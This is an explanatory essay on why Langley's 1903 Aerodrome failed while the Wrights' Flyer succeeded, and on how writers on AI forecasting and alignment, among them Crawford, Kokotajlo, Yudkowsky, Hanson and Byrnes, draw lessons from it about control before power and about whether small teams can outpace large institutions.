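# Langley's Aerodrome, the Wright Brothers and What AI Forecasters Conclude from Them

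## What happened in 1903

Samuel Pierpont Langley (1834–1906) was an American astronomer and the Secretary, or head, of the Smithsonian Institution in Washington. In the autumn of 1903, his team tried twice to fly an engine-driven machine with a pilot aboard, funded mostly by the US War Department. The machine fell into the Potomac River seconds after launch on both 7 October and 8 December, and the second time its pilot nearly drowned. On 17 December, nine days after the second attempt, Wilbur and Orville Wright, brothers who made bicycles in Dayton, Ohio, made four flights near Kitty Hawk, North Carolina, in a powered machine they had paid for themselves.

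Langley called his flying machines "aerodromes", from Greek words he took to mean "air runner". The Great Aerodrome is the piloted one of 1903, which came after his unpiloted models. The Flyer is the Wrights' powered aeroplane of that December.

### Langley's models and the army's money

Langley never went to university. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Aerodrome Fraud* (2013), he trained himself as an astronomer and ran an observatory in Pittsburgh, which he paid for partly by telegraphing the exact time to the Pennsylvania Railroad. He made his name studying the sun. In 1886 a lecture on flight caught his interest, and a year later he was Secretary of the Smithsonian. His standing mattered because flight was not a respectable subject. Langley and Manly (1911) recall in *Langley Memoir on Mechanical Flight*, the project's own record, that most people thought it a field for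 charlatans. Langley began the record, and Manly, his assistant, finished it after Langley's death.

Langley's early models ran on rubber bands and stayed up for a few seconds. On 6 May 1896 an unpiloted steam-powered model, Aerodrome No. 5, launched from a catapult on top of a houseboat in the Potomac and flew about 3,300 feet in a minute and a half. It had two pairs of wings, one behind the other, and a span of about 14 feet. Nobody had flown an engine-driven machine of that size before. When the steam ran out, it glided down onto the water. Alexander Graham Bell was there, and Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* quotes him on its "remarkable steadiness". In November a sister model flew 4,200 feet, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Langley's Feat—and Folly*.

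Langley wrote the next year that he had finished his part of the work and that the world could look to others for the rest, but he continued. His friend Charles Walcott, who ran the US Geological Survey, lobbied for government money, and the war with Spain in 1898 made the army receptive. The War Department's Board of Ordnance and Fortification, which had a yearly budget for experiments, granted $25,000 on 9 November 1898 and another $25,000 on 18 December 1899.

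Langley took no pay and told the Board that he expected to build the machine for $50,000 or less, which proved too low. According to Langley and Manly, the army's money ran out nearly two years before the last launch, and a Smithsonian fund paid for the work from then on. Sources differ on the total. *Rebuilding a Reputation*, an online history of the affair, gives $73,000, including the Smithsonian's share. *Winning Without Subsidies* (Grinder and Cooper, 2017) repeats a comparison by the Wrights' biographer David McCullough that implies a total of about $70,000.

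Much of the delay came from the engine. In December 1898 Langley signed a contract with Stephen Balzer, a New York engine builder, for a 12-horsepower engine weighing no more than 100 pounds, to be delivered by the end of February 1899. Balzer's design, in which the whole engine spun around its shaft, never produced more than about 8 horsepower. Charles Manly, whom Langley had hired in 1898 straight from an engineering degree at Cornell, fixed the cylinders in place, cooled them with water and kept improving the engine. By March 1903 it produced 52 horsepower and weighed 120 pounds, which was remarkable for the time. Manly was also going to be the pilot, although he had never flown.

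Langley expected the first trials to fail and had planned to send up a dummy instead of a pilot. By 1903 the project was so late that Manly offered to fly the machine himself. He argued that a pilot could correct small errors of balance and save months of repairs. Langley agreed with great reluctance. The closest they came to a rehearsal was on 8 August 1903, when a quarter-size model with a petrol engine flew about 1,000 feet in 27 seconds. It would have flown further if a workman had not overfilled the tank and upset the fuel mixture. The team took this flight as proof that they had calculated the full-size machine's balance correctly.

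### The two launches

The launching gear was a larger version of the one that had worked in 1896. It used springs to throw a car forward along a track on the roof of a houseboat. In September, fog ruined the batteries, so the engine would not start on the first day of good weather. The damp also opened the glued joints in the wing ribs, and the workmen bound them back together with surgeons' tape.

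At about 12.20 p.m. on 7 October, some 40 miles downriver from Washington, Manly ran the engine up to full speed and gave the order to let go. The car covered 60 feet of track in three seconds. At the end of the track Manly felt a shock, then a moment of floating free, before he realised that the nose was pointing steeply down. He turned the tail control as far as it would go, but nothing happened. Major Montgomery Macomb, who was there for the army, estimated that the aircraft hit the water about 50 yards in front of the boat. Under water, Manly pulled himself out from between the wires, then swam up and sat on the wreck to wait for a rowboat. The first thing he saw was a newspaper reporter, whose boatman was rowing hard to get there first.

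Manly told the press that day that the balancing had "proved to be incorrect", but he soon retracted this. The foreman, R. L. Reed, had found a bent metal guide on the launching car, and the team concluded that a post under the nose had caught in it and dragged the front of the machine down. Langley, who had stayed in Washington on business, published this as the corrected account, but it did little to improve the newspaper coverage. *The New York Times* ran the story as "Flying Machine Fiasco", according to WETA's *The Langley Aerodrome*.

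The men repaired the machine and changed only the small part that had caught. By December they didn't have the money to wait for spring. Late on the afternoon of the 8th, a tug towed the houseboat to the mouth of the Anacostia River, in Washington. Blocks of ice floated in the water, the light was fading, and the wind was gusting to 18 miles an hour and changing direction. Manly decided to go anyway, and Macomb timed the release at 4.45 p.m.

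The witnesses did not agree on what they saw. Reed, near the back of the track, saw the tail drop and drag about ten feet before the end. The head machinist, G. D. McDonald, was watching the engine and noticed nothing wrong until the machine reared up, hung vertically on its propellers and toppled backwards. Macomb, on a tug about 150 feet away, heard "a crashing, rending sound" and saw the rear wings collapse, but could not tell why. A photographer from *The Washington Star* took a picture of the machine standing on its tail with both rear wings broken.

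Manly went under with the wreck on top of him and his cork-lined jacket snagged in the fittings. He ripped the jacket in two, dived clear, and came up beneath a block of ice. He was unhurt. The tug's crew then broke the frame of the Great Aerodrome in half while trying to help in the dark.

Nearly all of this detail comes from Manly, who wrote that part of the memoir and had a strong motive to show that the machine was not at fault. He and Langley always blamed the launching gear, whereas later historians mostly blame the wings. Macomb's report, written for the project's funders, confirms at least the outline of Manly's account.

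In that report, dated 6 January 1904, Macomb wrote that neither launch had tested the machine in free flight, and that it would be "highly desirable" to get such a test before dropping the work. He also warned that even after a success, producing a useful machine would still take years of study and thousands of dollars. *Rebuilding a Reputation* quotes only the warning and presents it as the army's conclusion, which makes the report look more hostile than it was.

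Congress was the main obstacle to further funding. Representative Gilbert Hitchcock of Nebraska told a newspaper that the only thing Langley had ever made fly was government money. On 3 March 1904 the Board declined to fund more work, and it later admitted that it had acted "largely in view of the adverse opinions expressed in Congress and elsewhere". Some private investors were willing to fund Langley if they could turn the work into a business, but he refused to commercialise his research. He died in 1906 without making another attempt.

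### The Wrights

The Wrights' project started on 30 May 1899, when Wilbur Wright wrote to the Smithsonian, Langley's institution, to ask for reading material on flight. He described himself as "an enthusiast, but not a crank". According to the National Park Service's *What Dreams We Have*, the Smithsonian sent pamphlets, one of them by Langley, and Wilbur paid a dollar for a copy of Langley's work on air resistance. Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian curator interviewed by Air & Space Forces Magazine, thinks Langley's example helped persuade the brothers that flight was possible.

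The brothers began with gliders. They needed a steady wind of about 15 miles an hour, and used Weather Bureau records to find Kitty Hawk, on a remote strip of the Carolina coast. The parts of the glider they took there in 1900 were worth $15, according to *A Legacy of Greatness*, a history by the US aviation regulator, the FAA. They came back with new gliders in 1901 and 1902, and worked out their own tables of air pressure from wind-tunnel experiments. By the end of the 1902 season they had achieved flight control, meaning that the pilot could balance the glider and steer it in pitch (nose up or down), roll (one wing up, the other down) and yaw (nose left or right).

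The Wrights looked for an engine only after that. Orville Wright writes in *How We Made the First Flight* (1913) that they asked car and engine makers for an engine that would produce 8 horsepower and weigh no more than 200 pounds, got no offer they trusted, and built one themselves. Charlie Taylor, their mechanic, did the machine work, and the engine was running on a test block six weeks after they started the design. It produced 16 horsepower for a few seconds, then dropped to about 12.

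The Wrights' engine was crude next to Manly's by the usual measure, power-to-weight ratio. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography of the brothers, now on Project Gutenberg, gives the weight of the bare engine as 152 pounds, which works out to about 0.08 horsepower per pound. Manly's produced about 0.43, more than five times as much.

The Wrights also had setbacks that autumn. They reached camp on 25 September and met a gale of over 75 miles an hour. The propeller shafts twisted, and after they had been strengthened in Dayton, one of them cracked. The sprockets kept coming loose until the brothers fixed them with tyre cement, a method from the bicycle trade. Between these problems they practised on the 1902 glider, and each stayed up for more than a minute. Orville went home to make new shafts, and on the way back he read in a newspaper about Langley's second crash.

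On 14 December Wilbur won a coin toss and made the first attempt, from a slope. He raised the nose too far, stalled, and came down after three and a half seconds, breaking a skid. The brothers were still pleased, because the launching method had worked and the damage was slight. Smithsonian Magazine reprints a message of theirs that ends, "Success assured. Keep quiet."

Three days later they laid the track on level ground, facing a wind of 24 to 27 miles an hour. Five local people watched, three of them from the nearby lifesaving station. At 10.35 a.m. Orville flew 120 feet in 12 seconds, rising and darting down again because the front rudder was hard to manage. Wilbur then flew about 75 feet further. On his second turn, Orville flew a little over 200 feet in 15 seconds. At noon Wilbur made the fourth flight, 852 feet in 59 seconds. Because of the headwind, he had travelled more than half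 a mile through the air, according to the brothers' press statement, which Smithsonian Education reproduces. Shortly afterwards a gust rolled the Flyer over and wrecked it, and it never flew again.

Langley's model had covered nearly four times that distance over the ground in 1896, so the Wrights' claim to a first rests on more than distance. Orville carefully defined the first as a flight in which a machine carrying a man raised itself by its own power, flew forward without losing speed, and landed at a point as high as the one it started from. Wilbur's downhill hop on the 14th did not meet the last condition, and the brothers did not count it.

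The bicycle business paid for all this. According to Kelly's biography, building and flying the powered machine cost under $1,000 in cash, including train fares, and would have cost under $2,000 if the brothers had charged for their own labour.

| | Langley's Great Aerodrome | The Wrights' Flyer |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $50,000 from the War Department; $70,000 to $73,000 with Smithsonian funds | Under $1,000 in cash, from the bicycle business |
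| Staff | Langley, Manly, a foreman, machinists and other workmen, with Balzer on contract | Two brothers and one mechanic |
| Engine power | About 52 horsepower | About 12 horsepower |
| Piloted test flights before the powered attempt | None | Three seasons of gliding, plus practice in autumn 1903 |
| Result | Two launches, two crashes | Four flights, the longest 852 feet in 59 seconds |

McCullough's ratio of seventy to one comes from the first row, and it is a bit unfair. Langley's total covers five years of work, including a houseboat and a long struggle over an engine, while Kelly's figure is for the powered machine and may not include the earlier gliders. But glider parts cost $15, so no sensible correction would bring the two sums close.

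Writers on artificial intelligence use this story to argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across the full range of intellectual work. A forecast of when AGI will arrive is known in the field as a timeline. Because no AGI exists yet, forecasters compare it with a set of past cases, called a reference class. Early flight is an appealing case because people had wanted it for centuries, prominent people had dismissed it, and two outsiders succeeded nine days after a well-funded favourite failed. Some writers draw a lesson about who will build AGI, and others about how far to trust eminent people who call it distant. Most of them mention the Wrights, but few mention Langley, who fits the second lesson awkwardly because he was eminent and thought flight was close.

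## Why the Aerodrome failed, and the lesson of control before power

Langley and Manly blamed the launching gear for both crashes. Most engineers who have studied the Great Aerodrome since then blame the machine itself, because its wings were too weak and its pilot could barely control it. Any lesson about AI from the story depends on which explanation is right, because a jammed catapult would mostly be bad luck.

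### Too weak at full size

If a builder makes an aircraft four times as long but keeps its shape and materials the same, the wings have 16 times the area, because area grows with the square of length. Weight grows with the cube of length, so the aircraft weighs 64 times as much and each square foot of wing has to carry four times the load.

The Great Aerodrome's trouble started with how Langley's team kept its weight down. The quarter-size model that flew in August 1903 weighed about 53 pounds and had about 65 square feet of wing. Enlarging it four times in every dimension would have multiplied the wing area by 16 but the weight by 64, to some 3,400 pounds. The full-size machine did have 16 times the wing area, 1,040 square feet, but it weighed only 850 pounds with Manly aboard. That was also 16 times the model's weight, so both machines carried 0.82 pounds per square foot of wing. The team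 could only keep the weight that low by building the full-size frame much more thinly for its length.

Each of the Aerodrome's wings weighed about 29 pounds, less than one and a half times as much per square foot as the wings of the 1896 steam models. Those models were roughly a quarter of the size, so wings simply scaled up from them would have weighed four times as much per square foot as the originals.

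A rough calculation shows how enlarging a wing raises the stress in it. If a solid round spar, the main beam of a wing, is made four times as long but its weight may grow only 16 times, its thickness can only double. The load on it grows 16 times and acts four times further out, so the bending effect at the root grows 64 times. A beam twice as thick resists bending only eight times as well, so the stress in the wood is eight times as high. Hollow ribs and wire bracing offset some of this increase.

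The team knew that the wings were a problem. They turned a trial wing upside down and spread sand over it to imitate air pressure, and it began losing its shape before a quarter of the sand was on. They tried thicker ribs, aluminium tubes and I-beams, and settled on hollow spruce ribs with small partitions inside, like bamboo. Most of the trial wings carried 0.7 pounds of sand per square foot, but the machine later grew from a planned 640 pounds to 850, which took the real load past that figure. The still sand also couldn't reproduce the way air pressure shifts as a wing bends and twists.

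Langley had written in the Smithsonian's report for 1900 that an ordinary margin of safety would make a machine too heavy to fly, so every part had to be "on the edge of breaking down and disaster". When something broke, the workmen strengthened it and tried again. This was a sensible way to develop a 25-pound model, but much less so with a man on board and only enough money for two launches.

Peter Jakab, a Smithsonian curator, says in *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* that Langley "simply scaled up the smaller models". This is fair about the design, though it slightly undervalues the work of the people who made the ribs. Langley insisted on following the layout of the 1896 models as closely as possible because nothing else had ever flown. The team had also tested stacked wings, as on a biplane, and knew that they were stronger, but chose single wings because those gave more lift.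 They planned to try stacked wings after the first success.

The Wrights used stacked wings from the start. *1903 Wright Flyer Specifications* gives the Flyer 510 square feet of wing and a weight of 605 pounds without its pilot. With a 145-pound pilot, the wings held under a load of about 1.5 pounds per square foot, nearly twice that on Langley's wings.

### Balance without a pilot

Langley also wanted the machine to balance itself. Manly explained that a pilot who had not yet developed a feel for flying could die from a moment's inattention, and that learning would take too long. The models had flown well with nobody aboard, so the Great Aerodrome used their springy tail, a French invention called the Pénaud tail, to keep its nose level. Its wings tilted upwards from the body to resist rolling.

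Manly had two small wheels, one to change the angle of the tail and the other to turn a rudder. The rudder sat under the frame, in disturbed air and only about half as far back as the tail, so it had little effect. He had no control over roll. In 1900 the team had built a better automatic device, in which a pendulum worked the tail through a steam-driven piston. It did well in the workshop, but they never flew it, partly because they expected the jolt of the launch to disturb the pendulum.

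Manly later admitted that these arrangements were not ideal. He thought they would do for a few miles in calm air, and that a successful flight would bring in money to work on "the many problems of control, rising and alighting".

The Wrights worked on control first. Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, describes their method in *Developing a technology with safety in mind*, published by The Roots of Progress. The German glider pilot Otto Lilienthal had lost control in the air, fallen and broken his neck, and news of the accident helped prompt the brothers to start their work. Wilbur reasoned that once a machine was under control, "the motor problem will be quickly solved", and that an engine failure would then mean a slow descent instead of a fall.

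The Wrights sometimes flew their gliders as kites from the ground, so that a crash would do little damage. When they went up in the gliders, they stayed low over soft sand. They invented wing warping to control roll, using cables to twist the two sides of the wing in opposite directions so that one side lifted more than the other. They also discovered the tail spin and learned to avoid it. They built their wind tunnel because the published tables of air pressure had turned out to be wrong.

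Langley also had test models, and his last one flew. The team's photographs from August 1903 show its wings holding their shape perfectly. That flight was decent evidence about the full-size machine's balance, but it could not show whether the full-size wings, which were much thinner and four times as long, would hold.

### The catapult and the flights of 1914

Manly's case for blaming the catapult is stronger than it sounds, at least for the October launch. Reed, the foreman, had found the bent guide on the launching car. Manly also pointed out in 1921 that a photograph taken just after the release shows the front wings badly twisted and the rear wings straight, although both pairs were carrying weight. A snagged front post would explain the difference, because wires ran from that post to the front wings. Weak wings would have made the twisting worse, so both explanations could be true.

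The December failure is harder to explain this way, and later engineers have mostly sided against Langley. In their 1955 textbook *Aeroelasticity*, Raymond Bisplinghoff, Holt Ashley and Robert Halfman suggested that the wings failed through torsional divergence, in which the air twists a wing, the twist increases the load, and the load twists the wing further until something breaks. In 2004 Lorenzo Auriti and James DeLaurier of the University of Toronto tested models of the wings in a wind tunnel. They found that the load on the posts beneath the wings would have been enough to break them, and concluded that the Aerodrome could not have flown off the houseboat.

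In 1914, people tried to settle whether the Aerodrome could have flown by rebuilding and testing it, but hardly anyone involved was neutral. That January, an appeals court had ruled that Glenn Curtiss, a rival aircraft maker, was infringing the Wrights' patent. Evidence that Langley's machine could have flown before theirs would give Curtiss a new argument in court. Langley's friend Walcott, by then head of the Smithsonian, hired Curtiss to rebuild and fly the Aerodrome. The Smithsonian's observer, Albert Zahm, had been an expert witness for Curtiss in the patent case.

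Orville Wright later listed how the rebuilt machine differed from the original. Abbot (1942), in *The 1914 Tests Of The Langley "Aerodrome"*, printed the list in full and accepted its facts. These are some of the main changes:

| | 1903 | May and June 1914 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight with pilot | 850 pounds | 1,170 pounds |
| Launch | Catapult on a houseboat | Floats, from a lake |
| Wing ribs | Hollow | Mostly new, of solid laminated wood |
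| Wing curvature (depth divided by width) | 1/12 | 1/18 |
| Posts under each pair of wings | One, well in front of the main spar | Four, moved back under the main spar |
| Roll | Upward tilt of the wings only | Tilt, plus a movable rudder and tail |
| Engine and propellers | Dry batteries, carburettor filled with lumps of wood | Magneto, car-type carburettor, reshaped propellers |

Even so, with Langley's engine it never stayed off the water for more than about five seconds. Engler's history of the dispute, *Politically Incorrect*, puts the first hop at 150 feet. He adds that the old engine by then produced only about two thirds of its 1903 power. That is a fair excuse for the machine's performance, but it also means the hops are little evidence of how the machine would have flown in 1903.

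Zahm's crew then fitted an 80-horsepower Curtiss engine and a modern propeller. With those, according to Engler, the Aerodrome eventually flew 20 miles, the length of the lake, but none of its three pilots ever turned it more than a few degrees. In June 1915 the crew replaced the strengthened rear support with something close to Langley's single post, and the rear wings folded up, as they had in December 1903. Orville's brother Lorin, who was there under a false name, reported the collapse. Lorin wasn't a neutral witness either, but his report fits the wind-tunnel results.

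The Smithsonian announced a triumph anyway. In *First Man Carrying Aeroplane*, its official account, Zahm (1914) claimed that Langley had built the first aeroplane capable of sustained flight with a man aboard. Workmen restored the machine to its 1903 form, and the museum hung it with a label making the same claim. Orville sent the Flyer to a London museum in protest in 1928. Charles Abbot, who took over the Smithsonian that year, toned down the label but did not publish a full retraction until 1942. He wrote that the 1914 flights "did not warrant" the Smithsonian's claims, and he regretted that it had hired a man the Wrights had beaten in court to run the tests. The Flyer returned to the United States in 1948.

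Abbot left it to experts to say whether the original Aerodrome could have flown, but it very probably couldn't have. A clean launch in October might have given Manly a few seconds in the air, but the machine had weak wings, no roll control and no landing gear.

### What writers on AI make of it

Crawford concludes that inventors who put power ahead of control failed, and Langley is his best-known example. In AI terms, power would be what a system can do, and control would be people's ability to steer and correct it. But Crawford writes that he would not claim the pattern transfers directly to AI, and that it is for experts in each field to judge how careful to be.

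Langley's two launches are weak evidence for Crawford's point, because both ended before flight control had much chance to matter. They mainly show the danger of putting a man in an untested structure. The long straight flights over the lake are better evidence, because by then the machine had strong wings and plenty of power, but still nobody could turn it.

Crawford also says that the Wrights could not have solved the problem of control without building and testing a plane. John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems do what people intend), replied that this was technically true but misleading, because flying a plane without control was so dangerous that the brothers had to learn most of what they needed without flying one. They did this by using kites, watching birds and testing parts separately. Wentworth asks what the AI equivalent of a wind tunnel would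 be.

The disagreement is partly about words, since a piloted glider is already most of an aeroplane. But the question is still a good one, and Langley's quarter-size model suggests why it is difficult. A small version is useful only for studying properties that stay the same as it grows, and Langley's team trusted theirs too far. AI researchers who experiment on small models also have to guess which properties will hold in larger ones. The Wrights could test a wing in a tunnel, which is much safer than flying, but researchers can only test what an AI model does by running it.

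The parallel is weakest on who bears the risk. The Wrights mainly risked their own lives, which gave them a strong reason to be careful, although Orville later crashed during a demonstration for the army and killed his passenger, Lieutenant Thomas Selfridge. A company that trains a dangerous AI model puts most of the risk on other people. The danger of flying was also obvious. Crawford contrasts it with early work on X-rays, when technicians calibrated the machines with their bare hands and many later had to have those hands amputated. Anyone can see an aeroplane crash, but an AI system could go wrong for a long time while still looking useful.

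Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, thinks power deserves more of the credit. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he imagines a sceptic in the late 1800s who lists everything nobody understands about birds, such as how they soar and steer. The list would have been accurate but a poor guide to when aeroplanes would arrive, because stronger engines made cruder designs workable. He argues similarly that evolution produces complicated, efficient designs whether or not simpler ones would work, so the brain's complexity is weak evidence of how hard it is to build AI.

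Kokotajlo guessed that flight should have come at about the time when engines matched bird muscle in power-to-weight ratio. He then looked up the Flyer's engine and found that its ratio was close to that of bird muscle. An assistant collected figures for other engines, and the graph shows the ratio climbing over the years and reaching the level of bird muscle at about the time of the first flights. The data are incomplete, and many of the steam figures use the weight of a whole locomotive. For AI, the matching quantity would be compute, the computing power used to train and run models, and the milestone would be enough compute to train a network the size of a human brain for a human lifetime. He calls the case of flight "weak evidence" that this milestone matters.

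One critic objected that this was not a prediction, because the answer was already known, and that it was also off by a factor of ten. A defender replied that an AI forecast accurate to within a factor of ten would be better than any other available, but agreed that the prediction would have been far more impressive in 1890. Langley came closer to a real forecast. He argued in the 1890s that an engine producing one horsepower for every ten pounds or so would be enough for flight, even after allowing for losses. The Flyer's engine produced one horsepower for about every 13 pounds.

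Langley's workshop is also a good test of the theory. In September 1900 Manly had a patched-up engine running with wet cloths around its cylinders. It weighed 108 pounds and produced 18.5 horsepower, or about 0.17 horsepower per pound, twice the ratio of the engine that flew at Kitty Hawk three years later. It overheated after three or four minutes, but none of the Wrights' flights in December 1903 lasted a full minute. By 1903 the Great Aerodrome had one horsepower for every 16 pounds of loaded aircraft, compared with one for every 62 pounds in the Flyer.

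Power was necessary but far from sufficient. Kokotajlo partly allows for this, because he says that insight and experiment determined who invented flight, while engines determined the decade. A three-year gap fits that claim, and so do the flights over the lake, where 80 horsepower got a clumsy design into the air once Curtiss had strengthened it. But somebody still had to work out how to steer, and more horsepower didn't help with that. Kokotajlo ran into the same difficulty himself when he sketched a craft to show how easy flight becomes with very powerful engines. He said it would stay upright because its weight hung low, then had to admit that low weight doesn't make a craft stable. In a later review he stood by the argument, but said the mistake had made him take "missing important insights" more seriously as a possibility in AI.

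Observational Epidemiology's blog post *Are LLMs a Langley steam plane?* (August 2025) is gloomier, leaning towards the view that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are a marvellous piece of engineering on a dead-end path, as steam-powered aircraft were. It also considers an alternative taken from the comedian Bob Newhart, who imagined a company trying to run an airline with the Wrights' first aeroplane. In that case the technology is sound but not ready for the business that people want to build on it.

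Only Langley's earlier models ran on steam, though. The machine that fell into the Potomac burned petrol, as the Flyer did, so he had already given up the dead-end technology and failed for other reasons. The blogger's worry that something better would replace language models before they had a major effect has also proved wrong. By late 2026, systems built on language models were writing most of the code at the leading AI companies and had solved famous open problems in mathematics. A better design may still replace them.

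The comparison with Newhart's airline is harder to rule out, because companies can sell a sound technology for jobs it can't yet do. The blogger's concern about the money going into AI in 2025 applies in that case too.

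## Does a small team beat a rich institution?

Outside AI, the best-known moral of the story is that Langley had money and lost to two brothers who had a purpose. Simon Sinek's talk *How great leaders inspire action* (2009), which has more than 64 million views, did most to spread it. In TED's transcript, Sinek says Langley had every advantage, including the War Department's money, "a seat at Harvard" and a public that was rooting for him, while the Wrights had only the belief that a flying machine would change the world. He says Langley "wanted to be rich, and he wanted to be famous", and cites as proof that Langley quit on the day the Wrights flew.

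Langley didn't quit that day. Langley and Manly record that even after the army refused more money, Manly persuaded him to spend a small fund from friends on repairing the frame, in case more money turned up. He also doesn't seem to have been trying to get rich. He worked unpaid, turned away commercial backers and never patented anything, although friends urged him to. The Wrights did patent their invention, and they went to court over it.

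The public wasn't rooting for Langley either. He kept reporters out of his workshop and off the houseboat, and Manly blamed this for the bitter newspaper coverage that turned Congress against the project. Sinek also says that Langley's people "just worked for the paycheck". That doesn't seem to fit Manly, who crashed into the river twice, or the foreman, Reed, who stayed for ten years.

*You'll be shocked to learn that one of the most popular TED Talk stars...* (2020), a post on the blog Observational Epidemiology, accuses Sinek of defaming Langley, a pioneer, to sell books. It quotes *Scientific American*, which wrote in March 1904 that it took "moral courage of a high order" for a man with a secure reputation to try to build a flying machine. Langley may well have wanted more fame, but he already had plenty and was risking it.

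Setting aside the claims about motive, a cheap project did beat an expensive one. Some people who think about AI have argued for a similar conclusion on much better grounds.

### The case for a small team in AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In June 2011 he debated the economist Robin Hanson at a trading firm. They argued about whether the first group to set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, would quickly control far more of the world than the pioneers of farming or industry had. Hanson reports in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011* (2011) that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

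Yudkowsky pictured a "brain in a box in a basement": a small team adds a few deep insights to published work and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. According to the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, he argued that the brain can't be very complicated, because the human genome is small and most of it is probably junk. Humans also split from chimpanzees only about five million years ago, which left evolution little time to add complex new machinery. He guessed that AI needed about ten more major insights.

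Yudkowsky compared building a mind with building a star. People know that a star is hard to build because it takes an enormous amount of hydrogen. Building a mind feels hard because they don't know how to do it, but the problem may only be confusing. If so, the best approach is to find very good researchers and let them work without demanding a progress report in two years. He did not think anyone could solve the problem by throwing "warm bodies" or "warm computers" at it, which is why he wasn't very afraid of governments. Their big projects to build AI had failed, though he thought they did well when they funded long-term research.

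Steven Byrnes, who studies how future AI might learn the way brains do, defends an updated version in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He thinks language models will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at essentially everything. He expects somebody to discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. His evidence is the cortex, the brain's outer layer, which he describes as more or less one learning algorithm in 100 million repeating units. With one brain design, which evolved on the savannah, people later invented farming, computers and rockets. In his view, AI companies are making up for the missing core with huge amounts of computing power and labour.

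Byrnes guesses that training a human-level system from scratch would take about one gaming graphics card. He also thinks researchers might need between zero and 30 person-years to turn a method that looks irrelevant into superintelligence, compared with the millions assumed in the forecast *AI 2027*. Once the method was known, tens of thousands of groups around the world could use it, so governments would gain little by watching a few giant data centres.

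But the 30 person-years cover only the last part of the work. Byrnes thinks most of the work is getting a new method to look useful at all, and he notes that people have already spent decades and billions of dollars on the problem, so even in his account the small team finishes a job that many others began. He also concedes that very profitable technologies rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. His exceptions are wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin, a new shape of baseball bat and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction.

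Byrnes pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a math problem with a $1 million prize, to show that a simple idea can stay hidden despite large rewards. A proof came in November 2026, with the help of AI. His narrow point still holds, since the problem had been open for more than 160 years. But his prediction that language models would remain research conveniences, in the same class as Google, is now hard to defend.

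Neither argument depends on Langley. Yudkowsky reasoned from genes and brains, and Byrnes's list of sudden breakthroughs doesn't include the aeroplane. Langley is an awkward case for Yudkowsky because he had much of what Yudkowsky recommends. The army waited almost five years for a flight, and Langley chose his own people and had nothing to sell. But Yudkowsky also asks for a good method, which Langley lacked.

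### Lone genius bias

Chris Hallquist, a blogger, was puzzled that Yudkowsky expected an organisation the size of MIRI to compete with Google or the US Department of Defense. In *Lone Genius Bias and Returns on Additional Researchers* (2013), he partly attributed the disagreement to lone genius bias, his term for the habit of crediting individuals with advances that large groups made.

Hallquist's main example is the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project, which built it, involved more than 100,000 people, though some people think Einstein invented it. Physicists also had to do a lot of basic science before anyone could plan such a project. Hallquist also argues that science has become more collective over time. Nobel committees split more of their prizes than they used to. The prize for the Higgs boson went to two theorists and left out the many experimenters who found the particle. Papers with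 a single author have almost disappeared.

These trends show how scientists work now, not how much each extra scientist adds. On that question, Hallquist partly agreed with Yudkowsky, accepting that doubling the number of researchers rarely solves a problem twice as fast. Yudkowsky had gone further and written that science scales "ludicrously poorly" with numbers, because the world changed no more between 1970 and 2010 than between 1930 and 1970, despite far more scientists. Hallquist thought the problems had become harder, so it took more people to maintain the same pace. If he is right, a small team is at a growing disadvantage.

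Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI at the time, replied in the comments and conceded a great deal. He suspected that the easiest route to AGI was "to just throw a ton of bodies and computing power at the problem". He called the result a "Kludge AI", a collection of specialised modules and general learning algorithms that would work without any deep theory behind it, much as evolution had produced human intelligence. He didn't expect Google to manage it in 2013, but thought that a large organisation with the computers and researchers available 35 years later "very well might succeed".

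Muehlhauser still saw some chance for small groups. He thought that philosophical skill was rare and that hedge funds and spy agencies didn't know how to recruit for it, so MIRI and its friends might succeed first by understanding the problem better. He hoped they would, because he considered a Kludge AI very unlikely to be safe.

### What the Wrights owed to others

Hallquist doesn't mention the Wrights, who were two brothers with one mechanic. They are a weaker counterexample to his argument than they look, because they had a lot of help from people they had never met. In his 1899 letter to the Smithsonian, which *Information, Please* reprints, Wilbur asked for "all that is already known", so that he could add his "mite" and help whoever finally succeeded.

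Tom Crouch describes the Smithsonian's reply in Centennial of Flight's *The Experiments of 1899*. The Smithsonian sent pamphlets by Langley, Lilienthal and Edward Huffaker, who had worked for Langley. It also sent a reading list that included a history of flying machines by Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer. The bicycle shop's accounts for June show $5.50 spent on books about flying.

The most valuable thing the brothers learned from all this was which problems they could leave alone. They concluded that other people had more or less worked out how to build strong wings and light engines, and that the unsolved problem was balance. They were a little too optimistic about the wings, but they focused on the right problem from the start.

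In a May 1900 letter to Chanute, which *Afflicted with the Belief* reprints in full, Wilbur criticised Lilienthal for having practised far too little, with only about five hours in the air in five years. He said his own glider would closely resemble the "double-deck" machine that Chanute and Augustus Herring had tested in 1896 and 1897, except in how it twisted its wings. He also asked where he could find steady winds. He shared his plans because he expected no profit from the invention (Sinek is right about this much) and because the problem was "too great for one man alone and unaided to solve in secret". Yudkowsky, by contrast, told the audience in 2011 that his institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hope that everyone else published theirs.

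How much the brothers owed to Langley became part of their quarrel with the Smithsonian. In a private letter after Langley's death, they wrote that he had given them "a helping hand at a critical time" by recommending the right books. Abbot (1928), in *The Relations Between the Smithsonian Institution and the Wright Brothers*, admits that the Smithsonian's report for 1910 misleadingly printed this as though Wilbur had said it at a medal ceremony. Orville told Abbot that Langley's example had encouraged them, but that their designs rested entirely on their own laboratory work. Although the Smithsonian had reason to exaggerate the debt and Orville to play it down, the two accounts are broadly compatible, because Langley could give the Wrights confidence and suggest useful books while they did their own measurements.

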